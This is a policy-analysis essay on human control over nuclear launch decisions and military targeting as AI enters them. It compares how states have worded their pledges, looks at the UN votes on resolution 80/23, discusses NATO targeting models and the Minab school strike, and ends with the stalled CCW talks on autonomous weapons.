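The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but chose to keep humans in the loop. Those officers, however, would have had no superior to ask and little information beyond what the system gave them.

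A law North Korea adopted on 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. The law does not specify what "automatically" means, so either a computer or officers with sealed orders could launch the strike. Even if a computer launched it, Kim could maintain that a human had decided, since he had approved the plan.

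Washington, Moscow and Pyongyang have each planned for the possibility that their leader is dead or unreachable, and two of them called the planned response "automatic". These plans complicate a common argument that promises about the launch order are empty. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because political leaders would never have considered giving up such a decision. That is probably true of leaders who expect to be alive and reachable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, also argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and a government that believed them would have something to gain from breaking the promise.

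### Where AI is coming in

None of the American AI projects described here, all made public in 2025 and 2026, would hand the launch order to a machine. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI efforts to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mention progress in using AI to protect NC3 systems against cyberattack. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force also wants an AI tool to help maintain its ageing Minuteman III missiles, whose data sit in about 60 unconnected systems.

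US early-warning systems are already partly automated, and human operators interpret their output. By 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, as Agahi (2026) describes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to interpret confusing missile-defence data (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). It wanted a system that would merge radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and produce a warning within five seconds, with a confidence level, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони*, 2026). The system would also exchange data with automated command systems. It is meant to help shoot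 missiles down, not to advise on nuclear retaliation, but the two tasks rely on some of the same sensors.

Such tools could improve the president's decision. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi points out that AI could spot a faulty sensor or compare a suspicious heat signature with those of known missiles. Such software might have caught the Soviet error in 1983 before Petrov had to guess.

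*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers a use of AI safer when the stakes are low, humans have time to review the output, there are clear criteria for judging performance, and the system can be isolated if it fails. Missile maintenance meets these conditions fairly well. Early warning has high stakes and leaves too little time for review. Its performance is also only partly testable, because engineers can learn what a launch looks like from many missile tests but have no past nuclear missile attack to learn from. Agahi makes the related point that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a genuine threat. Petrov used this kind of context when he doubted the warning on the grounds that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

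Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees the same danger. In a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he argued that the gravest risks may come less from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons than from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions. He expects the most advanced models to worsen automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) adds that it is unclear what human control means once leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

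These are informed judgements, not measurements. The nearest thing to a real case comes from outside nuclear decision-making. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that the military had begun preparing to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks the mistake could have ended in human extinction, though that would have taken several further disasters in a row. The incident does show that a machine's false claim can get past the analyst who requested it and into military plans,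 even with people in charge throughout.

### Which parts of discreteness the nuclear case has

The answer depends on whether a president responds to a warning, a president strikes first, or a commander acts on authority granted in advance. The ratings use the same properties as before and are just as rough.

| Decision | One act? | One person? | One moment? | Rare? | Separable from inputs? | Separable from execution? |
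|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president answers a warning of attack | Yes, an authenticated order | Yes | Yes | Has never happened | To refuse, yes; to approve, hardly | Yes |
| The president strikes first | Yes, an authenticated order | Yes | Yes | Not since 1945, when the president's own part was unclear | Partly, since there may be time to check | Yes |
| A commander uses advance authority | No, the grant and its use are separate acts | No | No, years may lie between them | Has never happened, but the authority stood for decades | Hardly | Barely |

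A president's order has every feature that makes a promise easy to word, as the agreement claim requires. But the order is hard to separate from the information behind it, especially when the president is responding to a warning of attack, and warning is also where new software is being added. If a program had replaced Petrov in 1983 and reported five missiles with high confidence, the Soviet leader would still have made the decision, and a promise to keep the launch decision human would have been kept.

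## What happened when the nuclear promise was widened beyond the launch decision?

A program that took over Petrov's job would be compatible with the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it might well break one that the United States, Britain and France had made two years earlier, which also covers the work of informing the leader. Nuclear promises differ in what they require humans to control, from one act to a whole network of machines. The weapons and the governments that own them stay the same, so comparing these promises is the closest thing available to a controlled test of the agreement claim, which is that a commitment is easier to adopt when it covers a single, identifiable act. If the claim is right, we would expect the nuclear-armed states to accept the narrow wording and back away from the wider ones.

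### Three wordings

The Lima sentence, as the White House published it, covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Of the steps between planning and launch, that includes the president's choice and perhaps the code card that authenticates it. It doesn't include the warning and briefing that come before, or anything that happens after the order goes out.

The second wording dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, they promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" extends the promise to the warning crews, and "executing" extends it to the crews who fire. But the three governments have not defined "critical", which leaves them room to decide which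 actions count. Two officers could sincerely disagree about whether filtering out false radar tracks is a critical action or routine data processing.

The third comes mostly from governments without nuclear weapons. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, with or without AI in them. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments, as far as security allows, how they carry out those policies.

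This last wording is the broadest on only one of two readings. On the first, a network can be under human control as a whole while many of the steps inside it run by themselves. A program that did Petrov's job would then be acceptable as long as an officer supervised it and could switch it off. The Assembly would have asked for less than the three allies had already promised, since their wording puts a human into every critical action. On the second reading, the Assembly asked for more than the allies had promised, because it made no exception for uncritical systems. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, complained afterwards that it did not address what human control specifically involves for nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

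Three allies made the broad pledge before the narrow one was agreed with a rival in 2024, so the promise did not start narrow and widen.

### What each nuclear-armed state has said

The table sets each government's own statements, most of them collected by the Arms Control Association, beside its vote on resolution 80/23.

| State | What humans must control or decide, in its own statements | Vote on 80/23 |
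|---|---|---|
| United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (2022); the decision to use (2024); "informing and executing" again (2026) | Against |
| Britain | The joint pledge of 2022; also "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | Against |
| France | The joint pledge of 2022, which it recalled in 2026 | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Against |
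| China | The decision to use (2024); "all relevant weapons systems" (2025) | Abstained |
| India | Decisions to use (2025); "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Decisions on nuclear use; also the "informing and executing" wording, at a summit in Seoul (2024) | Abstained |
| Israel, North Korea | Nothing on the association's list | Against |

The wording of the American promise has changed slightly. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so the promise also covered the decision to stop. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but dropped the words "all actions critical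 to". The government can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical, but it might now be able to keep the promise with a single human somewhere in the warning process.

Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 concerns human actions "in execution of" the president's decisions, so it covers only the steps that follow a decision. A warning system run entirely by software would be consistent with it, because warning comes before the decision. The pledges therefore differ in which steps they cover as well as in how many. A government can add the steps before the decision, the steps after it, or both.

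Russia's phrase is the hardest to classify. It covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons", but a human can play a decisive role in that field without making any particular decision in it. The phrase is also no better defined than "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects as too vague.

### The case that breadth drove them away

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Six of them voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

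The best evidence for the breadth explanation is the number of states that support each version of the promise. Seven nuclear-armed states have said something about as strong as the Lima sentence, on a generous reading of Russia's position. Four have accepted the "informing and executing" wording, and none has endorsed human control over NC3 as a whole.

India's delegate told the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same speech, the delegate said that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was a very complex subject that needed more discussion, that AI might improve it, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India therefore abstained. This is very nearly what the agreement claim predicts, which is that a government will find it easy to promise human control over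 the single act and hard to promise it over the network around that act.

In 2024 China also stayed out of the wider promise and accepted the narrower one, but the wording may not be the only reason. In September, about 60 of the 100 countries at the Seoul summit adopted a "blueprint for action" on military AI that repeated the "informing and executing" wording, and China did not. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrow sentence in Lima. But GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* recalls that the White House had already said China was refusing to reserve nuclear decisions for humans at all. If so, China did not simply prefer the narrower of two offers. It may have changed its mind about the principle, or it may have wanted to make the concession to an American president in person rather than at a summit of a hundred delegations.

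France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This reason is not explicitly about the resolution's breadth, but it can be read as an objection to it. No government claims that letting AI take the launch decision would bring benefits. The benefits people describe come from using AI to spot faulty sensors, protect networks and maintain old missiles, so the complaint only makes sense about a text that covers those uses as well as the launch decision.

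Russia's objection to undefined terms can be read in the same way. Its delegate said there was no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and that commitments without one would be open to many interpretations, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. Russia may have had other motives for raising this, but it is the boundary problem, which is much worse for a network of sensors, command posts and radios than for a single order.

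### The case against

The resolution's breadth was probably not the main obstacle, because the states with the broadest pledges opposed it most strongly. The United States, Britain and France had promised human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions, and all three voted no. China and India, whose pledges on nuclear use are narrower, only abstained. The three Western powers also repeated their broad pledge in the same short paragraph in which they explained why they could not support the resolution. A government that objects to a text's scope does not usually restate a commitment of much the same scope alongside its objection.

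Governments that complained that the text said too little about AI's benefits did not all vote no. Australia wanted more balance and more about opportunities, but voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the sponsors could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, giving the balance between risks and opportunities as its reason. Because the same objection accompanied all three possible votes, it looks more like an explanation that governments add to their votes than the cause of them.

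Pakistan thought the text was too narrow and wanted it to cover risks beyond nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), Mennesson and Harjani report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), written for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. Pakistan also felt that the text ignored differences in how nuclear states manage NC3 systems and what they disclose about them. Russia, too, said it was counterproductive to separate nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states.

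Delegations can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, and the results can hint at their objections. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists two such votes. One was on a paragraph about AI's technical faults, such as hallucinations and biased training data, which won 94 votes in committee, compared with 115 for the whole text. The other was on the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda. There was no separate vote on the paragraph that demands human control over NC3, which is the one that makes the text broad. This suggests that some delegations disliked the description of AI and the prospect of an annual debate at least as much as the scope. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that has pledged human control would look foolish voting against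 that paragraph alone and could reject it quietly by voting against the whole text.

Negotiation did not help much either. Mexico, which led the work, had consulted other delegations since July and stressed that the text created no new body and cost nothing. Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had given up a considerable part of their ambition in order to win more support, and that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to back the text anyway. The concessions may have turned a few no votes into abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted yes.

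### Who was asking, and how

Several other things changed along with the scope, so the comparison is much less controlled than it appears. The nuclear-armed states wrote the first two wordings about themselves, while other governments wrote the third for them.

The UN General Assembly recorded the draft's sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the nuclear-armed states reject. The draft did not mention that treaty. It quoted the Lima sentence and the "informing and executing" pledge with evident approval, though it credited the pledge only to France and Britain. But it opened by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. In the same joint statement, France, Britain and the United States named five other nuclear resolutions they could not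 support, so they might have rejected this one even if it had been much narrower.

The vote totals are consistent with this. The AI resolution won 118 votes, and only nine states opposed it. On the same day, the Assembly passed its yearly resolution in support of the ban treaty by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Allies of the United States seem to account for much of the difference. Japan, for instance, voted against the ban treaty resolution and abstained on the AI one. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, likewise attributes the AI resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

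The resolution's verb, "demands", may also have mattered. A government can "affirm the need" for something, as Biden and Xi did, without conceding anything to others. "Demands" is a strong word for an Assembly that can only recommend, and a government that votes for a demand on itself accepts that others are entitled to make it. Neither Russia nor the three Western powers mentioned the word when they explained their votes, so its effect is a guess. Russia did make a related objection to the forum, calling the resolution premature and saying that states possessing nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions. That objection would apply equally to a resolution about the launch decision alone.

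A simpler explanation for the United States is that it had come to oppose UN action on AI in general. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and in 2025 it voted against a similar one, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In its *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 text, the American delegation said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A government with that policy would probably oppose a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons however short it was. Elsewhere, too, the United States became less willing to join joint texts but kept the broad nuclear promise. It endorsed the broad wording in Seoul in 2024, but at the next summit, in A Coruña in Spain, it declined to join the declaration, as did China, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility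 Declaration*. Yet it repeated the "informing and executing" promise in its own report in May 2026.

This does not explain the British and French votes. The general resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5 on the same day as the nuclear one. Britain had voted for it in committee, according to the UN General Assembly's lists, and France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained in the final vote. So five nuclear-armed states raised no objection to a resolution on AI in every kind of military activity but withheld their support from the nuclear one, which covers a single kind of system.

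A broad subject, then, does not by itself put governments off. The general resolution mostly invited them to informal meetings in Geneva, whereas the nuclear one set out how a handful of them should run their most secret systems and called on them to publish policies on this. Governments may be put off by the range of things they would have to do, but it may also simply be that nuclear-armed states do not take instructions about nuclear weapons from states that have none.

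### The conferences of 2026

The next attempt came at the NPT's review conference in New York, where members decide by consensus. The first draft of the final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. By the fourth revision that reference was gone, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), leaving milder language about discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

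The conference ended on 22 May without agreement on any document, though not because of AI. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe a deadlock in which the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. They also report that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. They do not say that the five removed the reference to human control, which may simply have been dropped when the document was cut from 13 pages to eight.

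However it happened, the loss of that sentence is a problem for the breadth explanation. The sentence was short and appeared to commit the five to little more than they had already said in various forms. The United States, Russia and France had restated the principle in their national reports to the same conference. If modest wording were enough to secure agreement, this sentence should have survived. Breadth could still be the reason it didn't, since "human control over nuclear weapons" is wider than control over the decision to use them and might include storage, targeting and maintenance. But Britain had promised control of its weapons "at all times" in 2022 without apparent difficulty.

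On 4 December 2026, the ban treaty's members called for human control of nuclear weapons. Like resolution 80/23, the call was broadly worded and came from the same camp. It adds little to the comparison because the author and the scope again changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

To test whether the nuclear-armed states objected in 2025 to the breadth of the text or to its sponsors, the same sponsors would have to put the Lima sentence alone to the General Assembly. They could do so in the session that opened in September 2026, because Resolution 80/23 put the subject on its agenda, though eight states voted against even the paragraph that did this. If the nuclear-armed states voted for the short text, breadth would have been a large part of their objection in 2025. If they refused, even though most of them have already made the same statement publicly, their objection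 would be to the sponsors.

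## Where in a military strike is the decision to kill made?

Each of the nuclear promises is about one leader's order. An ordinary air strike has no such obvious single decision, because many people may work on it for months and several of them have to approve it. Anyone who promises that humans will make the decision to kill has to say which part of that work they mean. Western armed forces describe the steps from finding a target to attacking it with two standard models, one for targets they know about in advance and one for targets that appear during an operation.

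### The planned cycle and the quick one

NATO plans its strikes in a cycle of six phases. Ekelhof (2018) describes the cycle in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drawing on military doctrine, training courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Before the cycle begins, the member governments approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots.

1. The commander turns the governments' aims into military objectives and sets limits, for instance on civilian harm.
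2. Staff look for possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank what is left. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.
3. Specialists choose a weapon for each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces.
5. The assigned unit plans its mission and carries it out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which may change the objectives for the next round.

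In practice the phases overlap, and people go back and forth between them.

The quick model has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A crew finds something of interest, establishes its position and identity, and tracks it. In the "target" step, somebody weighs the law and the likely civilian harm and approves the attack. The crew then uses force, which is the "engage" step, and assesses the damage.

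In a planned strike, this sequence takes place during phase 5. When a target appears too late to be included in the plan, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter, the sequence replaces most of the cycle. One small team may then complete all the checks in a few minutes. Sari concludes from both models that choosing a target is "not a single decision point" (*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

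### A warehouse and a radar

Suppose software flags a warehouse as a hidden ammunition depot, a commander adds it to the list of approved targets, and a pilot bombs it. At least ten points in this strike could count as the decision to kill.

| Point | Who or what acts | Why it might be the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approving "supply depots" as a set of targets | Governments | Nobody may attack anything outside the set |
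| Setting objectives and limits | Commander | They determine which depots are worth attacking |
| Picking out this warehouse | Software | Otherwise nobody might have looked at it |
| Checking the intelligence | Analysts | They can drop the warehouse |
| Checking the law | Lawyers and staff | They can rule it out |
| Approving the list | Commander | It is the first formal choice of this building |
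| Choosing the bomb and estimating civilian harm | Specialists, with software | It affects who else may die |
| Giving final approval and assigning the target | Commander | It turns a plan into an order |
| Identifying the building from the air | Pilot and sensors | It is the last check |
| Releasing the bomb | Pilot | Nobody can take it back |

The other strike uses a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Sari describes a real one, the Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks air-defence radars. Its users don't need to know where any radar is when they launch it.

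| Point | Who or what acts | Why it might be the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approving hostile radars as a type of target | Commander and lawyers | It settles what may be attacked |
| Storing the radars' signatures and setting how close a match must be | Specialists | It settles what the weapon will treat as a radar |
| Choosing the area and the time | Commander | It limits which radars are at risk |
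| Launching the weapon | Operator | It is the last human act |
| Detecting a signal and matching it | Weapon | It singles out one radar for the first time |
| Diving onto the radar | Weapon | It is the use of force |

The Harpy can search for two and a half hours after launch. If the target radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack by itself, so a machine also makes the final decision not to strike.

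The Harpy has little room for error in choosing a target, because it identifies a hostile radar by the signal that makes it one. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb. This weapon would search for several types of vehicle, rank the ones it found and choose among them. It would identify each type by what it had learned about its appearance, so it might mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher.

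### Four places to draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, has argued since 2014 that the functions that matter are selecting targets and attacking them. It calls these the critical functions, and says most other things a weapon does by itself, such as steering, raise little concern. A promise to reserve both critical functions for humans would allow the warehouse strike, since a person approved the building and a person released the bomb, but would forbid the radar strike.

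The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons by the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, but proposes banning only those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration, keep them away from civilians and require human supervision. These rules might allow the use of a Harpy over an empty desert.

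A more permissive standard places the decision at activation, when a human launches the weapon or switches it on. Both strikes meet this standard, because the pilot released the bomb and the operator launched the munition. Roorda (2015) takes roughly this view in *NATO's Targeting Process*. He thinks armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and humans decided when and how to use each weapon.

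Treating activation as the decision to kill can also demand a lot of the commander. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. A commander could probably make that judgement for a weapon active for ten minutes over an enemy airfield, but hardly for one active for two hours over a city.

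Sari objects that the law requires someone to verify the particular object under attack, but at launch no such object has been identified yet. So either no autonomous weapon can be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe, or a machine may do part of the verifying. The objection is good, but it matters less under the ICRC's preferred conditions. If everything in the area that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, it makes little difference that nobody knows which target it will hit.

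A third possibility is to require that a human approve each target. This is one way to put into practice the meaningful human control over individual attacks that the British campaign group Article 36 has long called for. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. The warehouse strike meets the requirement, but the radar strike fails because nobody approved that radar. A government could reply that its commander had approved "all hostile radars in this valley", and if that counts, the radar strike passes too. The requirement also doesn't say how carefully anyone must look, so a commander who approves two hundred targets in an afternoon satisfies it as fully as one who spends the afternoon on a single target.

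Ekelhof thinks the debate has concentrated too much on the weapon and should examine human control across the whole targeting process. A Pentagon specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the targeting work. Software that selects which images those staff see, or labels a figure in them as hostile, can therefore matter more than software in the bomb.

On that view, the judgments of the two strikes may be reversed. The warehouse strike looks bad if the analysts approved the nomination with little scrutiny, and the radar strike looks acceptable if officers took care over the signatures, the area and the timing. However, Ekelhof does not say how much control is enough, so this approach does not rule out either strike in advance.

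| Where the line falls | Warehouse strike | Radar strike |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and attacking | Allowed | Forbidden if humans must do both; allowed within strict limits under the ICRC's proposal |
| Activation | Allowed | Allowed; on the ICRC's view, only if every possible strike would be lawful |
| Approval of each target | Allowed | Forbidden, unless approving a category counts |
| The whole process | Depends on the work done before the bomb's release | Depends on the work done before the launch |

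This is the boundary problem in a military setting. Yet most of the human steps are quite discrete when judged one at a time by the properties used earlier for the nuclear order.

| Decision | One act? | One person? | One moment? | Rare? | Separable from inputs? | Separable from execution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander approves the warehouse | Yes, though NATO's cycle has two approvals | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly, since the file is all the commander has | Yes |
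| The pilot releases the bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, if the pilot can see the building | No |
| The operator launches the munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, since it depends on the stored signatures | Yes, by up to hours |

A strike has several discrete acts, and governments have not agreed on which of them is the decision. For nuclear weapons, American officials settled this by giving the president sole authority. Armed forces could do something similar for other strikes. NATO's procedure for urgent targets already goes part of the way by giving a named role the authority to approve an attack. A promise to keep the decision for humans could refer to whoever holds that authority. This counts against the idea that strikes are inherently too gradual for a promise to name a decision, though the person with authority might still have little left to decide.

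### Software that only advises

Decision-support software sorts intelligence, classifies objects and recommends targets, but never uses force. Sari notes that, by definition, at least one human decision comes between its output and an attack. The software therefore satisfies both a rule that a human must activate the weapon and a rule that a human must approve the target. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons leaves such software out. Only a rule that covers the whole targeting process would apply to it.

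Armed forces have good reasons to want targeting platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps demonstrated the system with a team of 20 people, who did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that at least 157 people died, 120 of them pupils, though other counts differ slightly. Intelligence staff had reportedly raised doubts years earlier about how the military's target database classified the school, but nobody updated the entry. A former analyst said in a documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years and often did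 not.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to a summary in a partisan newsletter, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

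Eleven days after the strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If Petraeus is right, the attack on the school was consistent with that promise, because a person approved the target and the missiles were not selecting targets autonomously.

How much that person could have noticed depends partly on how much time they had. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours early in the campaign, and that Grok, xAI's AI assistant, generated 2,000 of them. The attacks averaged one target every 69 seconds. If 20 people on duty around the clock had divided the targets equally, each would have had about 23 minutes per target. At the 1,000 targets an hour that the Pentagon reportedly hopes to generate, each would have 72 seconds. There may be many more reviewers, but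 they would also have other work.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that under such conditions people stay in the process mainly to approve what the software proposes. Both think AI is removing friction, which they value because these delays are when somebody might doubt a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise warns that decision support can erode the judgement needed to apply the law.

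Minab is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the error seems to have been in the database before any AI used it. Human planners have made similar mistakes. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to the US government, whose account China did not accept, analysts had put a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show where the embassy was. AI may well have left less time for doubt at Minab, but nobody has shown that a slower process would have saved the school. The strike resembles a single round of the test in which someone plants errors to see whether people catch them. People missed this error, but one case is little evidence of how often they would miss others.

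Software might also have caught the mistake, for instance by comparing the database with recent images. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may prevent some errors, but it also makes a human's final decision depend more on checks done by software.

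### The law's answer

Many lawyers would say there is no need to find a single decision, because the laws of war have never depended on there being one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, places a duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military one. The United States never ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

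During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out such duties. Most governments now read the rule more broadly. The British military manual applies it to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. In the warehouse strike, that would include the commander, the planning staff and probably the pilot. The duty also continues until the attack, and Danish and Norwegian manuals specify that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil it.

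Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one somebody checked. Different people can do these tasks at different times. So the 1977 drafters made binding law about a decision with many steps without saying which step was the decision. This is a serious problem for the agreement claim if the rule does reserve something for humans.

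The ICRC believes Article 57 requires human judgment, because people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Sari disagrees, arguing that the article specifies who has the duty but not what tools they may use to fulfil it. If a machine verifies targets reliably enough, and waiting for a human would create too great a military disadvantage, Sari thinks a commander may give it all four tasks. On this reading, Article 57 sets the standard for checking targets and determines who is responsible, but leaves open whether a human does the checking. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians limits how armed forces use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on them.

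The word "feasible" makes the rule flexible, so people can disagree about whether it has been broken. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once fast, AI-assisted targeting becomes normal, armed forces will judge that less checking is feasible and treat more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes. The law would then require less of them, even though its wording had not changed.

When many people share a duty, it can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a failure, which is known as the problem of many hands. At Minab, some analysts apparently knew that the database was out of date, but the person who approved the strike may not have known. Lawyers would then ask whether that person should have known. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But without the Pentagon's inquiry, outsiders cannot tell who among those who planned or decided on the attack knew that the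 entry was old.

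## Did disagreement over the boundary stop a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since May 2014 and still have no treaty. The reason may be disagreement over the boundary, or it may be that the countries building these weapons do not want a treaty. Looking at what diplomats were arguing about each time the talks stalled helps to tell these explanations apart.

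### What held up the talks before 2026

The talks began as informal meetings. In late 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a committee of government delegates. Most of its early setbacks had no obvious connection with definitions.

| Year | What went wrong | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The group lost its first session | Some governments had not paid their dues |
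| 2018 | The parties gave the group less time for the following year and no clear goal | A few governments resisted anything more ambitious |
| 2020 | The group met less than planned | The pandemic |
| 2021 | The group could not submit a report on its work to that year's review conference | Russia and other opponents blocked it |
| 2022 | The March session could not open formally | A Russian complaint about its delegates' travel |

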